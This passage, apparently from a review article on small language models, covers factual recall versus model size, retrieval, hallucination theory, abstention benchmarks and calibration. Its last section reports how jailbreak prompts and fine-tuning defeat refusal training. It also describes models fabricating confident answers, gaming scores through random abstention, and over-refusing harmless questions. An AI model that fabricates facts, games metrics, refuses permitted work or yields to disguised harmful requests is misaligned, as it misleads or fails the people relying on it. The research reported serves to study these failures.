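Models of the same size can score differently. When Li used the scores to estimate parameter counts, the 90% prediction interval spanned a factor of about 3.2 in each direction, so a model that scored like a typical 8B model could have anywhere from 2.5 to 26 billion parameters. Differences in training data, chat training and willingness to answer can affect a model's score as much as tripling its size. Some small Qwen models scored like models a third as large.

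Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the code for the first version of Li's paper scored answers differently from the paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting these problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5, a closed model, from about 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li replied that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and later published a revised version, from which the figures above come. The flat trend over time held in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC made, including comparisons within the same developer and the same model family. They also point out that nobody had meant the Densing Law to cover factual recall, so Li's result limits its scope rather than refuting it.

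Letting a model reason before answering added only 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models, and nothing in the most obscure tier.

How often people write about a subject also explains only part of how accurately models recall facts about it. For the most prominent entities in Li's test, models gave the right name 73% of the time and the right founding year 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. A model learns a fact from the pages that state it, and pages that merely mention its subject don't help much. Thousands of pages mention a famous bridge, for example, but few give its opening date.

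### Predicting when a reference is invented

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change (about 1.2 million published works) to preventing school dropout in rural areas (32). A service that Smith co-founded checked the references against scholarly databases. In a comparison with human reviewers, it missed some real papers but never accepted an invented one. Each reference received a quality score from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance.

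For the 16 dense models in the main analysis (those that use all their parameters for every token), the best fit was

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\,\log_{10} P + 0.46\,\log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

Here $P$ is the parameter count in billions, $S$ is the number of published works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the DPO loss. The formula gives these scores for the two extreme topics:

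| Parameters | Climate change | Rural school dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 8B | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70B | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405B | 0.81 | 0.35 |

A model must be about twice as large to get the same score on a topic with a tenth as many publications. The increase is much larger for the rarest topics, which are tens of thousands of times rarer than the most common. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need tens of trillions of parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout.

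The formula explains about 60% of the variance ($R^2$ = 0.599), with size contributing 42 percentage points and topic frequency 18. This leaves much for training to explain, and Smith and colleagues note that models of the same size sometimes differed by as much as 0.23 in quality. They could not see any model's training data, so they used the number of publications on a topic as a proxy for how often it appeared there. References are also unusually hard to get right, because the author, title, year and journal all have to match.

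The smaller models produced references by filling in a template. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, and the checker could verify 22 of them. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years of publication. Qwen3 8B used 62 surnames for the first authors of its 236 references, and a Smith appeared under all 24 topics. The 8B Llama model did better, with 30% of its references fully verified and 42% not verified at all, compared with 72% and 13% for the 405B model. The real papers that the 8B model recalled were also more famous, with a median of 2,419 citations against 806 for the 405B model.

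### The cost of compressing random facts

These studies show that small models miss more facts, but a wrong answer alone doesn't reveal whether the model never met the fact or met it and stored it badly. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, separate the two possibilities with information theory. They imagine a set of questions whose answers are completely random, and a learner that sees some of the answers, compresses them into a limited memory and then has to answer every question. They prove that its error rate $\mathcal{E}$ satisfies

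$$\mathcal{E} \;\geq\; c\,\delta^{\star}(B/M) + (1-c)\,\frac{K-1}{K}$$

- $M$ is the number of questions whose answers the learner has seen, and $c$ is their share of all the possible questions.
- $K$ is the number of possible answers to each question.
- $B$ is the size of the memory in bits.
- $\delta^{\star}(r)$ is the lowest error rate that any method can achieve with $r$ bits per fact.

The first term covers facts that the learner has seen but can't store perfectly, and the second covers guesses about facts it hasn't seen. With ten possible answers, storing one exactly takes $\log_2 10$ = 3.32 bits, so a memory of 160 bits has room for 48. Suppose there are 192 questions. A learner that has seen 48 answers can recall them all and must guess on the other 144, for an overall error rate of 67.5%. If it has seen 96, it has only 1.67 bits for each and will get at least 26% of them wrong. The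 extra training data can still lower the overall error rate, to about 58%, because the learner has to guess on fewer questions.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Qwen3-8B by teaching it random pairs of names and digits through a small set of added parameters. The model made more errors on the training pairs as the number of pairs grew. With more trainable parameters, it could learn more pairs before its errors increased. This supports the general idea, although the number of added parameters is only a rough proxy for $B$.

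Real facts aren't random, and assuming they are ignores links between them that help a model. If a town is in Bavaria, it is also in Germany, and its mayor probably speaks German. Wang and colleagues extend the bound to cases where one stored fact answers several questions, which reduces the effect of the memory limit. Lu and colleagues' experiments suggest that models use such links less than they could, at least when they must answer immediately. A model that writes out its steps can recall two dates and subtract them, as in the Eiffel Tower example, without storing the difference.

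The bound also assumes that every question is equally likely. People ask about Paris far more often than about a village in the Ardennes, so a model that uses its memory for popular facts will do much better in practice than the formula suggests. The bound also requires the learner to answer even when it has no relevant information, while a chat model can decline.

### Retrieval

If facts take up too much room in the weights, they can be stored elsewhere. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from them. The number of facts available to the model then depends on the size of the document collection. Lu et al. and Smith et al. both recommend retrieval for rare facts.

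Ren's assistant is a good test of the idea with small models. It holds 87 clinical guidelines, cut into 63,650 passages. A 300-million-parameter model turns the nurse's question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program then finds the three passages with the most similar numbers, and Gemma 4 E4B writes an answer with citations.

Retrieval did not improve the answers. On the Kenyan cases, E4B's answers included 32.8% of the key facts without retrieved passages and 27.9% with them. The share of harmful answers stayed at about 16%. A better search model and a program to re-rank the passages improved the search results on a benchmark but barely changed the answers. Larger models did not benefit either, and on the second benchmark, retrieval reduced a 33B model's performance more than E4B's.

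Ren mainly blames the small model, which often fails to turn what it reads into specific advice, but poor retrieval may contribute more than Ren suggests. On Ren's own search benchmark, 78% of the retrieved passages contained something useful, compared with only about 40% on the Kenyan cases. In one pair of questions about the same patient, "severe nausea" retrieved a passage that named drugs, and E4B listed them. The medical term, "hyperemesis gravidarum", retrieved a definition and a study exercise, and E4B recommended "an antiemetic" without naming one, even though the right passage was in the collection.

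Ren's result also depends on the questions, which mostly concern standard care. E4B can already answer some of these reasonably without retrieval, so a mediocre passage can make its answers worse. If the question were about an obscure founding year, the model would be unlikely to have a correct answer for the passage to displace. Ren's result is a reason not to add retrieval to everything, but it doesn't show that retrieval fails for the facts a model is least likely to have stored in its weights.

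### Faithfulness to supplied documents

To rule out search errors, Ren also gave E4B passages already rated as highly relevant for 2,989 questions. Two other models checked its answers for claims that contradicted the passages or went beyond them. Depending on the instructions in the prompt, 2.6% to 3.6% of E4B's answers contained such a claim, compared with 6.3% to 6.7% for Gemma 3n E4B, an earlier model of similar size. The range for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters was 1.0% to 3.7%, so a small model can stick to its sources about as well as a very large one.

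The true error rates are probably higher, because the first checker missed some errors. When Ren had the second checker read a sample of the answers that the first had passed, the estimates for E4B rose to between 19% and 54%. Ren considers these estimates inflated, since the second checker counted sound medical detail as an error whenever the three passages didn't mention it. The comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute error rates.

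Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, reports a far worse result for another small model. IBM's Granite-4-Tiny invented answers to 96.3% of a set of questions for which the correct answer was that the information wasn't in the documents in its prompt. The prompt held 369 leases, sales reports and staff evaluations, about 128,000 tokens in total, which Roig generated from a database of fictional people and companies. The questions asked about people who appeared in none of the documents, or about details that a document left out, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no clause on pets.

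The tasks in the two tests were nearly opposite. Ren gave E4B three relevant passages and counted departures from them, never treating a refusal as an error. Roig gave Granite-4-Tiny hundreds of documents that did not contain the answer and counted any response except a refusal or its equivalent as an error. Ren's test therefore does not show how E4B would respond to Roig's questions.

Granite-4-Tiny still invented answers to 93.2% of such questions when the prompt was about 32,000 tokens long, so prompt length explains little of its result. Model size isn't the main cause either. At 128,000 tokens, the rate was 32.5% for Qwen3-4B, 35.4% for Llama 3.1 405B and 71.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. A model can also be better at finding information and still invent more answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered 51% of questions about single documents correctly, compared with 33% for Llama 3.2 3B, but it invented answers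 almost twice as often.

A retrieval system puts its model in Roig's situation whenever the search fails to find the answer. In Ren's collection, about one Kenyan question in ten had no passage that answered it fully. Ren tried to detect bad searches from the similarity score between question and passage, so that the program could leave those passages out. The score ranked a relevant passage above an irrelevant one only 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A cutoff strict enough to discard nearly nine-tenths of the passages also discarded three-quarters of those that fully answered the question, and most of the passages it kept still lacked a full answer.

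## Hallucination: answering without knowing

A model that lacks a fact can abstain by replying that it doesn't know. It hallucinates when it instead presents a false statement as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example from DeepSeek-V3, a very large open-weight model. They asked it for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

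Ignorance and hallucination need separate measures. Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | 800 | 300 |
| Abstained | 100 | 600 |
| Accuracy | 10% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 89% | 33% |
| Omniscience Index | −70 | −20 |

The models are equally ignorant, as far as the test can tell, but model A gives 500 more false answers. The measures in the last three rows come from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis:

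$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{n} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad \text{Omniscience Index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{n}$$

Here $c$ is the number of correct answers, $p$ the number of partially correct ones, $i$ the number of incorrect ones, $a$ the number of abstentions, and $n$ the total. For model A, the hallucination rate is 800/900 = 89% and the index is 100 × (100 − 800)/1,000 = −70.

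The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, including those it declined to answer. It is easily confused with the share of the model's answers that are wrong. For example, if a model is asked 1,000 questions, declines 600 and gets 300 of the other 400 wrong, its hallucination rate is 33% (300 of 900), but 75% of its answers are wrong (300 of 400).

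### Why base models make things up

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination with an argument that has three premises:

- Generating valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from false ones.
- Facts that appear only once in the training data set a minimum for a base model's error rate.
- Tests that grade answers as simply right or wrong reward guessing.

To support the claim about generating and classifying, they imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. They then prove that

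$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own output that is false.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements it misclassifies in the "Is-It-Valid" test.
- $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements.
- $\delta$ measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text that they make up.

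The proof has two cases. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above the threshold and will sometimes write it. If the classifier rejects valid statements, some of the training text falls below the threshold, and a well-calibrated model gives statements below the threshold a total probability equal to their share of the training text. Valid statements are too few to take up much of that probability, so most of it goes to false ones.

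A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". A well-calibrated model that misclassifies 20% of birthday claims will therefore write false ones at least 39% of the time. Pre-training tends to keep the calibration error $\delta$ small, because if the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements it accepts, rescaling those probabilities would lower the training loss.

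The premise about rare facts applies this result to facts with no pattern behind them. In a large sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next item will be new, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be ones the model has never seen. It can only guess at these, and almost every guess will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with 99% probability, the error rate is at least

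$$s - \delta - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $s$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, $W$ is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ), and $N$ is the number of training examples. The guarantee is weak for small datasets. With $s$ at 20% and perfect calibration, a million birthdays guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, while 100 million guarantee 18%.

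This minimum comes from the data and holds for a model of any size, even one that memorizes all its training data. Small models do much worse, since they often fail to store facts that appear dozens of times in that data. Kalai and colleagues separately analyze errors caused by limits on what a model can represent. Their example is an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. A small model that lacks the capacity to store a fact is similarly limited.

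### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

After pre-training, a developer can train a base model to abstain when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when uncertain.

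They checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA and a harder version of MMLU. Nine grade this way and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate chat answers from 1 to 10. Under its grading instructions, admitting ignorance may still score lower than giving a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

They propose to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, with a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a mistake. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, an answer has an expected score of

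$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) - (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p - t$. Abstaining scores zero, so answering beats it only when $p$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. For 75%, the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.

The same incentive can appear in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a factual question under GRPO, with one lucky guess, six wrong guesses and one abstention. The table shows the advantage each kind of attempt receives, which determines whether training makes it more or less likely.

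| Attempt | Wrong answers earn 0 | Wrong answers earn −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess | +2.65 | +2.33 |
| Abstention | −0.38 | +0.90 |
| Wrong guess | −0.38 | −0.54 |

Training with right-or-wrong rewards discourages abstention exactly as much as a false answer, but penalizing mistakes makes abstention more likely. The lucky guess still scores highest in this group, but such guesses are rare, and a group without one would favor abstention even more.

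### Objections to the argument

Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucination isn't inevitable. A program with a database of questions and answers could answer those questions, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never state a falsehood. The minimum error rate applies only to models whose probabilities match the training text, and chat training can change those probabilities. A developer can therefore reduce a small model's hallucinations without adding knowledge.

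The claim about grading has less support than the mathematics. The survey of benchmarks shows that guessing raises scores, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in real models comes from developers trying to raise those scores. The claim also fits some small models better than others. Zephyr's developers trained it on GPT-4's ratings of chat answers, not on benchmark accuracy. Those ratings could also encourage guessing by favoring confident answers.

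The model of arbitrary facts is also idealized, since it assumes that each answer is random and can be written in only one way. Real facts are partly predictable, which should lower the error rate. For instance, a person's name is a clue to their nationality. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when a fact can be worded in several ways.

It is hard to decide how much to penalize a wrong answer. A wrong drug dose does far more harm than a wrong film date, but Kalai and colleagues concede that matching penalties to real harms is impractical because the harms depend on the use and the user. They propose stating the confidence threshold openly, even if it is arbitrary, so that one model can adapt to different thresholds. Jackson and colleagues chose a penalty of 1, which makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence. They tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong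 answer, but they don't mention the 50% threshold.

### How chat training adds to the problem

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to answer questions even when it doesn't know the answers. For example, a large model may write a training example that gives the opening year of a provincial museum, which the small student model never stored. The student can't learn from one example how to find such years, but it can learn to answer questions about them with a confident four-digit number. The 2023 models that imitated ChatGPT behaved much like this, gaining an authoritative tone while their scores on factual questions fell.

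Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and others, which found that fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. This is a reason to stop fine-tuning early, or to build the training examples from what the model already knows.

A later experiment, though in mathematics, shows the benefit of training a model on examples in its own words. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the solutions supplied with GSM8K, and its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. When they trained it on its own correct solutions instead, accuracy rose to 94.6%.

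Preference training also encourages hallucination, because judges tend to favor long answers and will prefer almost any plausible answer to a bare "I don't know". Each detail added to an answer is another chance of error. If a model gets each claim right 90% of the time, independently of the others, an answer with three claims is entirely correct 73% of the time and one with ten claims 35% of the time.

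Preference training can still reduce some falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that both DPO and training with a reward model make models repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions less often. A judge can recognize a popular myth, but not an invented birthday, without looking it up.

### Confidence after preference training

A model can only abstain sensibly if it has some indication of which answers are likely to be wrong. To measure this, Xie and colleagues asked a model whether its own answer was correct. They defined its confidence as the probability of "Yes" as the next token, divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability of the chosen option instead.

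They report two measures, calibration error and AUROC. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers sorted by confidence. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data, which covered seven benchmarks. The table gives averages over those benchmarks.

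| Version | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 78.2 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The figures from Xie and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable. Both methods lowered calibration error, a drop the researchers attribute to higher accuracy. Only DPO made the model worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and most of that decline came from mathematics, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, both methods improved calibration and AUROC.

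The original model was also a poor baseline, because Alibaba had already trained it with GRPO. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a clearer comparison from OpenAI, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

The theory behind the claim is reasonable. Suppose a model's answers to some type of question are right 70% of the time. Supervised training on examples labeled "Yes" or "No" pushes its probability of "Yes" toward 70%, because that fits the labels best. If training instead rewards each correct verdict, always choosing "Yes" maximizes the reward, so the probability moves toward 100%. But supervised fine-tuning had an advantage in this experiment, because the training data included examples of judging answers on the same seven benchmarks.

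Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, found a larger effect in Llama 3.1 8B. They had the model solve GSM8K problems and then mark each answer PASS or FAIL. They trained one version with DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions, and another on pairs of right and wrong verdicts.

| Version | Accuracy | Own errors flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 83.1% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
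| DPO on solutions | 86.6% | 44.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on verdicts | 83.6% | 46.3% | 4.3% |

Even the model trained to check answers caught fewer of its errors. Both trained versions also raised fewer false alarms, so part of the change is a greater tendency to approve any answer. The samples are small. Out of 350 problems, the original model made 59 errors and flagged 40 of them, while the version trained on solutions made 47 and flagged 21. The more accurate model thus missed 26 errors, up from 19.

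These are errors of reasoning and calculation, so the result may not apply to factual errors. But together with Xie and colleagues' DPO result on GSM8K, it suggests that preference training can make a small model worse at judging its own mathematics.

A model's confidence may also contain useful information about its errors that the model rarely uses. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B answered 53% of TriviaQA questions correctly, and its confidence was off by 41 percentage points on average. Its confidence was still usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.775. On AA-Omniscience, the same model almost never abstained.

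### Omniscience scores and model size

AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources, and an automatic filter removed easy and ambiguous ones. Each question has a short, exact answer, and the model being tested has no documents or tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash grades the answers.

At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero on the index. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, with slightly lower accuracy and far fewer wrong answers. Among open-weight models, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with size, while hallucination rates didn't reliably fall. They singled out NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 for scoring better on the index than models of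 similar or larger size.

Early 2026 results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard show the same pattern within model families. The index in the last column can be calculated from the other two figures.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 1.1 | 36.7 | −35 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 12.8 | 79.7 | −57 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 14.7 | 82.4 | −56 |
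| Qwen3.5 27B | 21.0 | 79.7 | −42 |
| Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | 31.4 | 89.1 | −30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.8 | 98.8 | −83 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.5 | 89.5 | −66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 41.8 | −30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.4 | 74.7 | −41 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B V2 | 11.3 | 61.0 | −43 |

Accuracy rises with size in all three families. The hallucination rate is lower in the larger Gemma model but much higher in the larger Llama model, and the largest Qwen model has the highest rate in its family. Nemotron Nano has a better index than Gemma 3 27B despite slightly lower accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B has an even better index, matching a Qwen model with about 50 times as many parameters, because it abstains so often.

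A model that tends to abstain on one task may not do so on another. In Roig's test with missing information, Llama 3.1 8B invented answers more than twice as often as Qwen3-4B. On AA-Omniscience, a later version of Qwen3-4B had a hallucination rate of about 80%, roughly twice that of Llama 3.1 8B.

By September 2026, some of the smallest models had the lowest hallucination rates. MiniCPM5-1B, from the Chinese open-source group OpenBMB, led Artificial Analysis' leaderboard at 1% when run without reasoning, and the 3B model G9v3-3B came second at 12%. In October, the company replaced the test with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions too many models could answer, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the new test, 8%, behind two versions of Gemini 4 at 4%. Small models have not caught up in knowledge. The highest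 accuracy on the new test is 79%, for Claude Fable 5.2, while the small models with published scores on the old test mostly answered between 1% and 16% of the questions correctly.

### Training small models to abstain

A simple remedy is to add fine-tuning examples in which the model hedges or declines to answer, as Google DeepMind did for Gemma 4. But the right examples depend on what the model knows, so one set can't fit both a 2B model and a 30B model. A model trained to say "I don't know" about a fact it has stored learns to withhold that fact, while training it to answer questions beyond its knowledge encourages guessing.

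Such examples have not been enough to prevent hallucination in Gemma 4. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B* (2026), an announcement of a small model for laptops and phones, reports AA-Omniscience hallucination rates of 85% for Gemma 4 E2B, 64% for E4B and 89% for the much larger 26B-A4B.

Liquid AI added a stage of reinforcement learning on knowledge questions to its own model's training. The reward depends on the model's average success over several attempts at a question, which helps to distinguish stored facts from lucky guesses. If a model gives three different birthdays in three attempts, at most one can be right. The stage was meant to make the model abstain from questions it can't answer reliably while keeping the facts it has stored.

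| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-8B-A1B (October 2025) | 7.3% | 92.5% | −78 |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B (May 2026) | 8.7% | 36.5% | −25 |

The share of questions the model answered wrongly fell from about 86% to 33%, while the share it answered correctly rose slightly. If it had stopped answering questions at random, it would have lost right answers too, so it must have become better at choosing what to answer, learned more, or both. Liquid AI also tripled the amount of pre-training text and made the new model reason before every answer, so the figures don't isolate the effect of training it to abstain.

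Another option is to have the model state its confidence, and to reward it for the accuracy of that confidence as well as for correct answers. A common way to score confidence is to deduct the squared difference between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the average deduction is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which is smallest when $q$ equals $p$. A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores best on average by stating 30%, and scores worse if it states a higher or lower figure. The user or a program can then choose a confidence threshold for each task, instead of the developer fixing one in training.

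### Needless abstention

A model can also improve its scores by refusing questions at random, including some it would have answered correctly. Suppose model B from the opening example refuses a random half of the 400 questions it used to answer. It now has 50 right answers, 150 wrong ones and 800 abstentions. Its hallucination rate drops from 33% to 16% and its index rises from −20 to −10, although it gives 50 fewer correct answers and is no better at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Random refusals raise the index of any model that gives more wrong answers than right ones, as nearly every small model does on this test.

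Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would score zero. That score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models at launch. They suggest halving the penalty for wrong answers, which would lower the break-even confidence for answering from 50% to 33%, but a model that always refused would still score zero.

A model can score well largely by declining to answer, as MiniCPM5-2B shows. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it an index of −12, compared with −53 for Qwen3.5 9B, and attributed the result to abstention. MiniCPM5-2B tried only 29% of the questions and answered 8% of the total correctly, half as many as Qwen3.5 9B. When it did answer, it was right about 28% of the time, compared with about 19% for Qwen3.5 9B. It is therefore somewhat better at choosing which questions to answer, but most of its answers are still wrong. Its 1B predecessor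 scored −1 in May, which Artificial Analysis also attributed to declining most questions.

Abstaining is less of a drawback when a search program or a larger model can take over. Xie and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA by retrieving documents only when Qwen3-4B's confidence fell below a threshold. The original chat model's confidence was usually close to 0% or 100%, so raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%. At a 70% threshold, the fine-tuned model searched for 58% of the questions and gained 18.8 points in accuracy, compared with 19.8 points when it searched for all of them.

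## Why refusal training fails against jailbreak prompts

A model refuses when it could answer but shouldn't, for example when someone asks for help with a fraud, whereas it abstains when it doesn't know the answer. Developers teach refusal by fine-tuning a model on harmful requests answered with refusals, or on preference pairs in which the refusal is the chosen answer. Testers then send the model harmful requests and measure the attack success rate, which is the share that get a harmful answer. They can ask plainly or use jailbreak prompts, and a model can pass one test and fail the other.

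### Three different failures

A small model may give a harmful answer for any of three reasons:

- Nobody taught it to refuse, so it complies with plain requests.
- It refuses plain requests but complies with disguised ones.
- It refused at release, but its owner has since retrained it.

Zephyr had no refusal training, so the scam message it wrote on request is not evidence about jailbreaks. Tunstall and colleagues left safety to later work, noting that safety data is harder to compile by distillation.

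In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 70 harmful questions to 59 small chat models, both plainly and disguised with 11 jailbreak methods. Dolly-v2-3b gave harmful answers to 76% of the plain questions, and no jailbreak method raised that rate. Phi-3 Mini gave harmful answers to only 14% of the plain questions but to 87% with the most effective methods. Dolly behaves like a model that never learned to refuse, while Phi-3 Mini learned to refuse in a way that doesn't carry over to disguised requests.

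Publishing a model's weights creates a separate problem, because others can then retrain it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes how a short fine-tuning run on a few harmful examples can undo a model's refusals, and how fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them by accident. Resistance to jailbreak prompts does not guarantee resistance to fine-tuning, which changes the model itself. Anyone who adapts a small model for an innocent purpose has reason to retest its refusals afterwards.

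### Helpfulness against safety

Jailbreaks can defeat refusal training in large models as well as small ones. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) studied three large closed models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. When asked plainly, GPT-4 complied with one of 32 harmful requests and Claude with none. But for every request, at least one of the jailbreaks tested worked on each model.

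Wei and colleagues call one explanation for this failure "competing objectives". Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but a jailbreak sets them against each other, so that a refusal would be an unlikely continuation or would break an instruction that looks harmless. Wei and colleagues argue that a larger model would not solve this, because the conflict lies in the training objective. For example, the reinforcement learning of the time penalized a model for moving away from its starting point even while teaching it to be safe.

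They could not see how the companies had trained these models, so their evidence was indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats their explanations as hypotheses. Open-weight models allow a more direct test because some developers publish versions from before and after preference training. Wang and colleagues compared such pairs. The table shows attack success rates in percent, with averages over plain requests and the 11 jailbreak methods.

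| Model | Plain requests, before DPO | Plain requests, after DPO | Average, before DPO | Average, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM 2B | 18.6 | 45.7 | 41.7 | 60.5 |
| H2O-Danube 1.8B | 61.4 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| H2O-Danube2 1.8B | 41.4 | 51.4 | 55.7 | 62.7 |

All three models became easier to jailbreak on average, and MiniCPM also became much more willing to answer plain harmful requests. The models with DPO often began by refusing and then complied. The researchers suggest that the preference data rewarded general helpfulness and contained too few safety examples. This explanation fits how DPO works. When the data ranks a helpful answer above a refusal, training makes the refusal less likely relative to that answer. Pairs that rank the refusal higher should have the opposite effect, so the result points to a problem with the data more than with DPO.

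If helpfulness and safety conflict, models should also refuse some harmless requests. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested 24 models on harmful prompts and on harmless questions about sensitive subjects. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless questions, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Qwen3.5 4B responded safely to 98.6% of the harmful prompts but answered only 78.7% of the harmless questions. Llama 3.3 70B responded safely to only 51.7% of the harmful prompts but answered 98.7% of the harmless questions. The trade-off isn't absolute, because Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed model, scored above 90% on both.

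### Safety examples cover too little ground

The other explanation from 2023 is mismatched generalization. A base model learns from a vast range of text, while refusal training uses a much smaller and less varied set of examples. The finished model can therefore interpret requests in forms that the refusal examples don't cover, and it may answer harmful requests in those forms instead of refusing.

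Training a model to refuse jailbreak prompts can have a narrow effect. Wei and colleagues found that Claude v1.3 refused every attack of one well-known type, which Anthropic had apparently trained it to resist. It even refused a harmless question put in the same way, yet other types of attack still worked. Larger models can also have additional weaknesses. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read requests in one unusual format, so it gave no harmful answer to most of them, while GPT-4 could read them and sometimes complied. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety training has to keep pace with a model's abilities. Adversarial training tries to widen the coverage by using inputs that make the current model fail.

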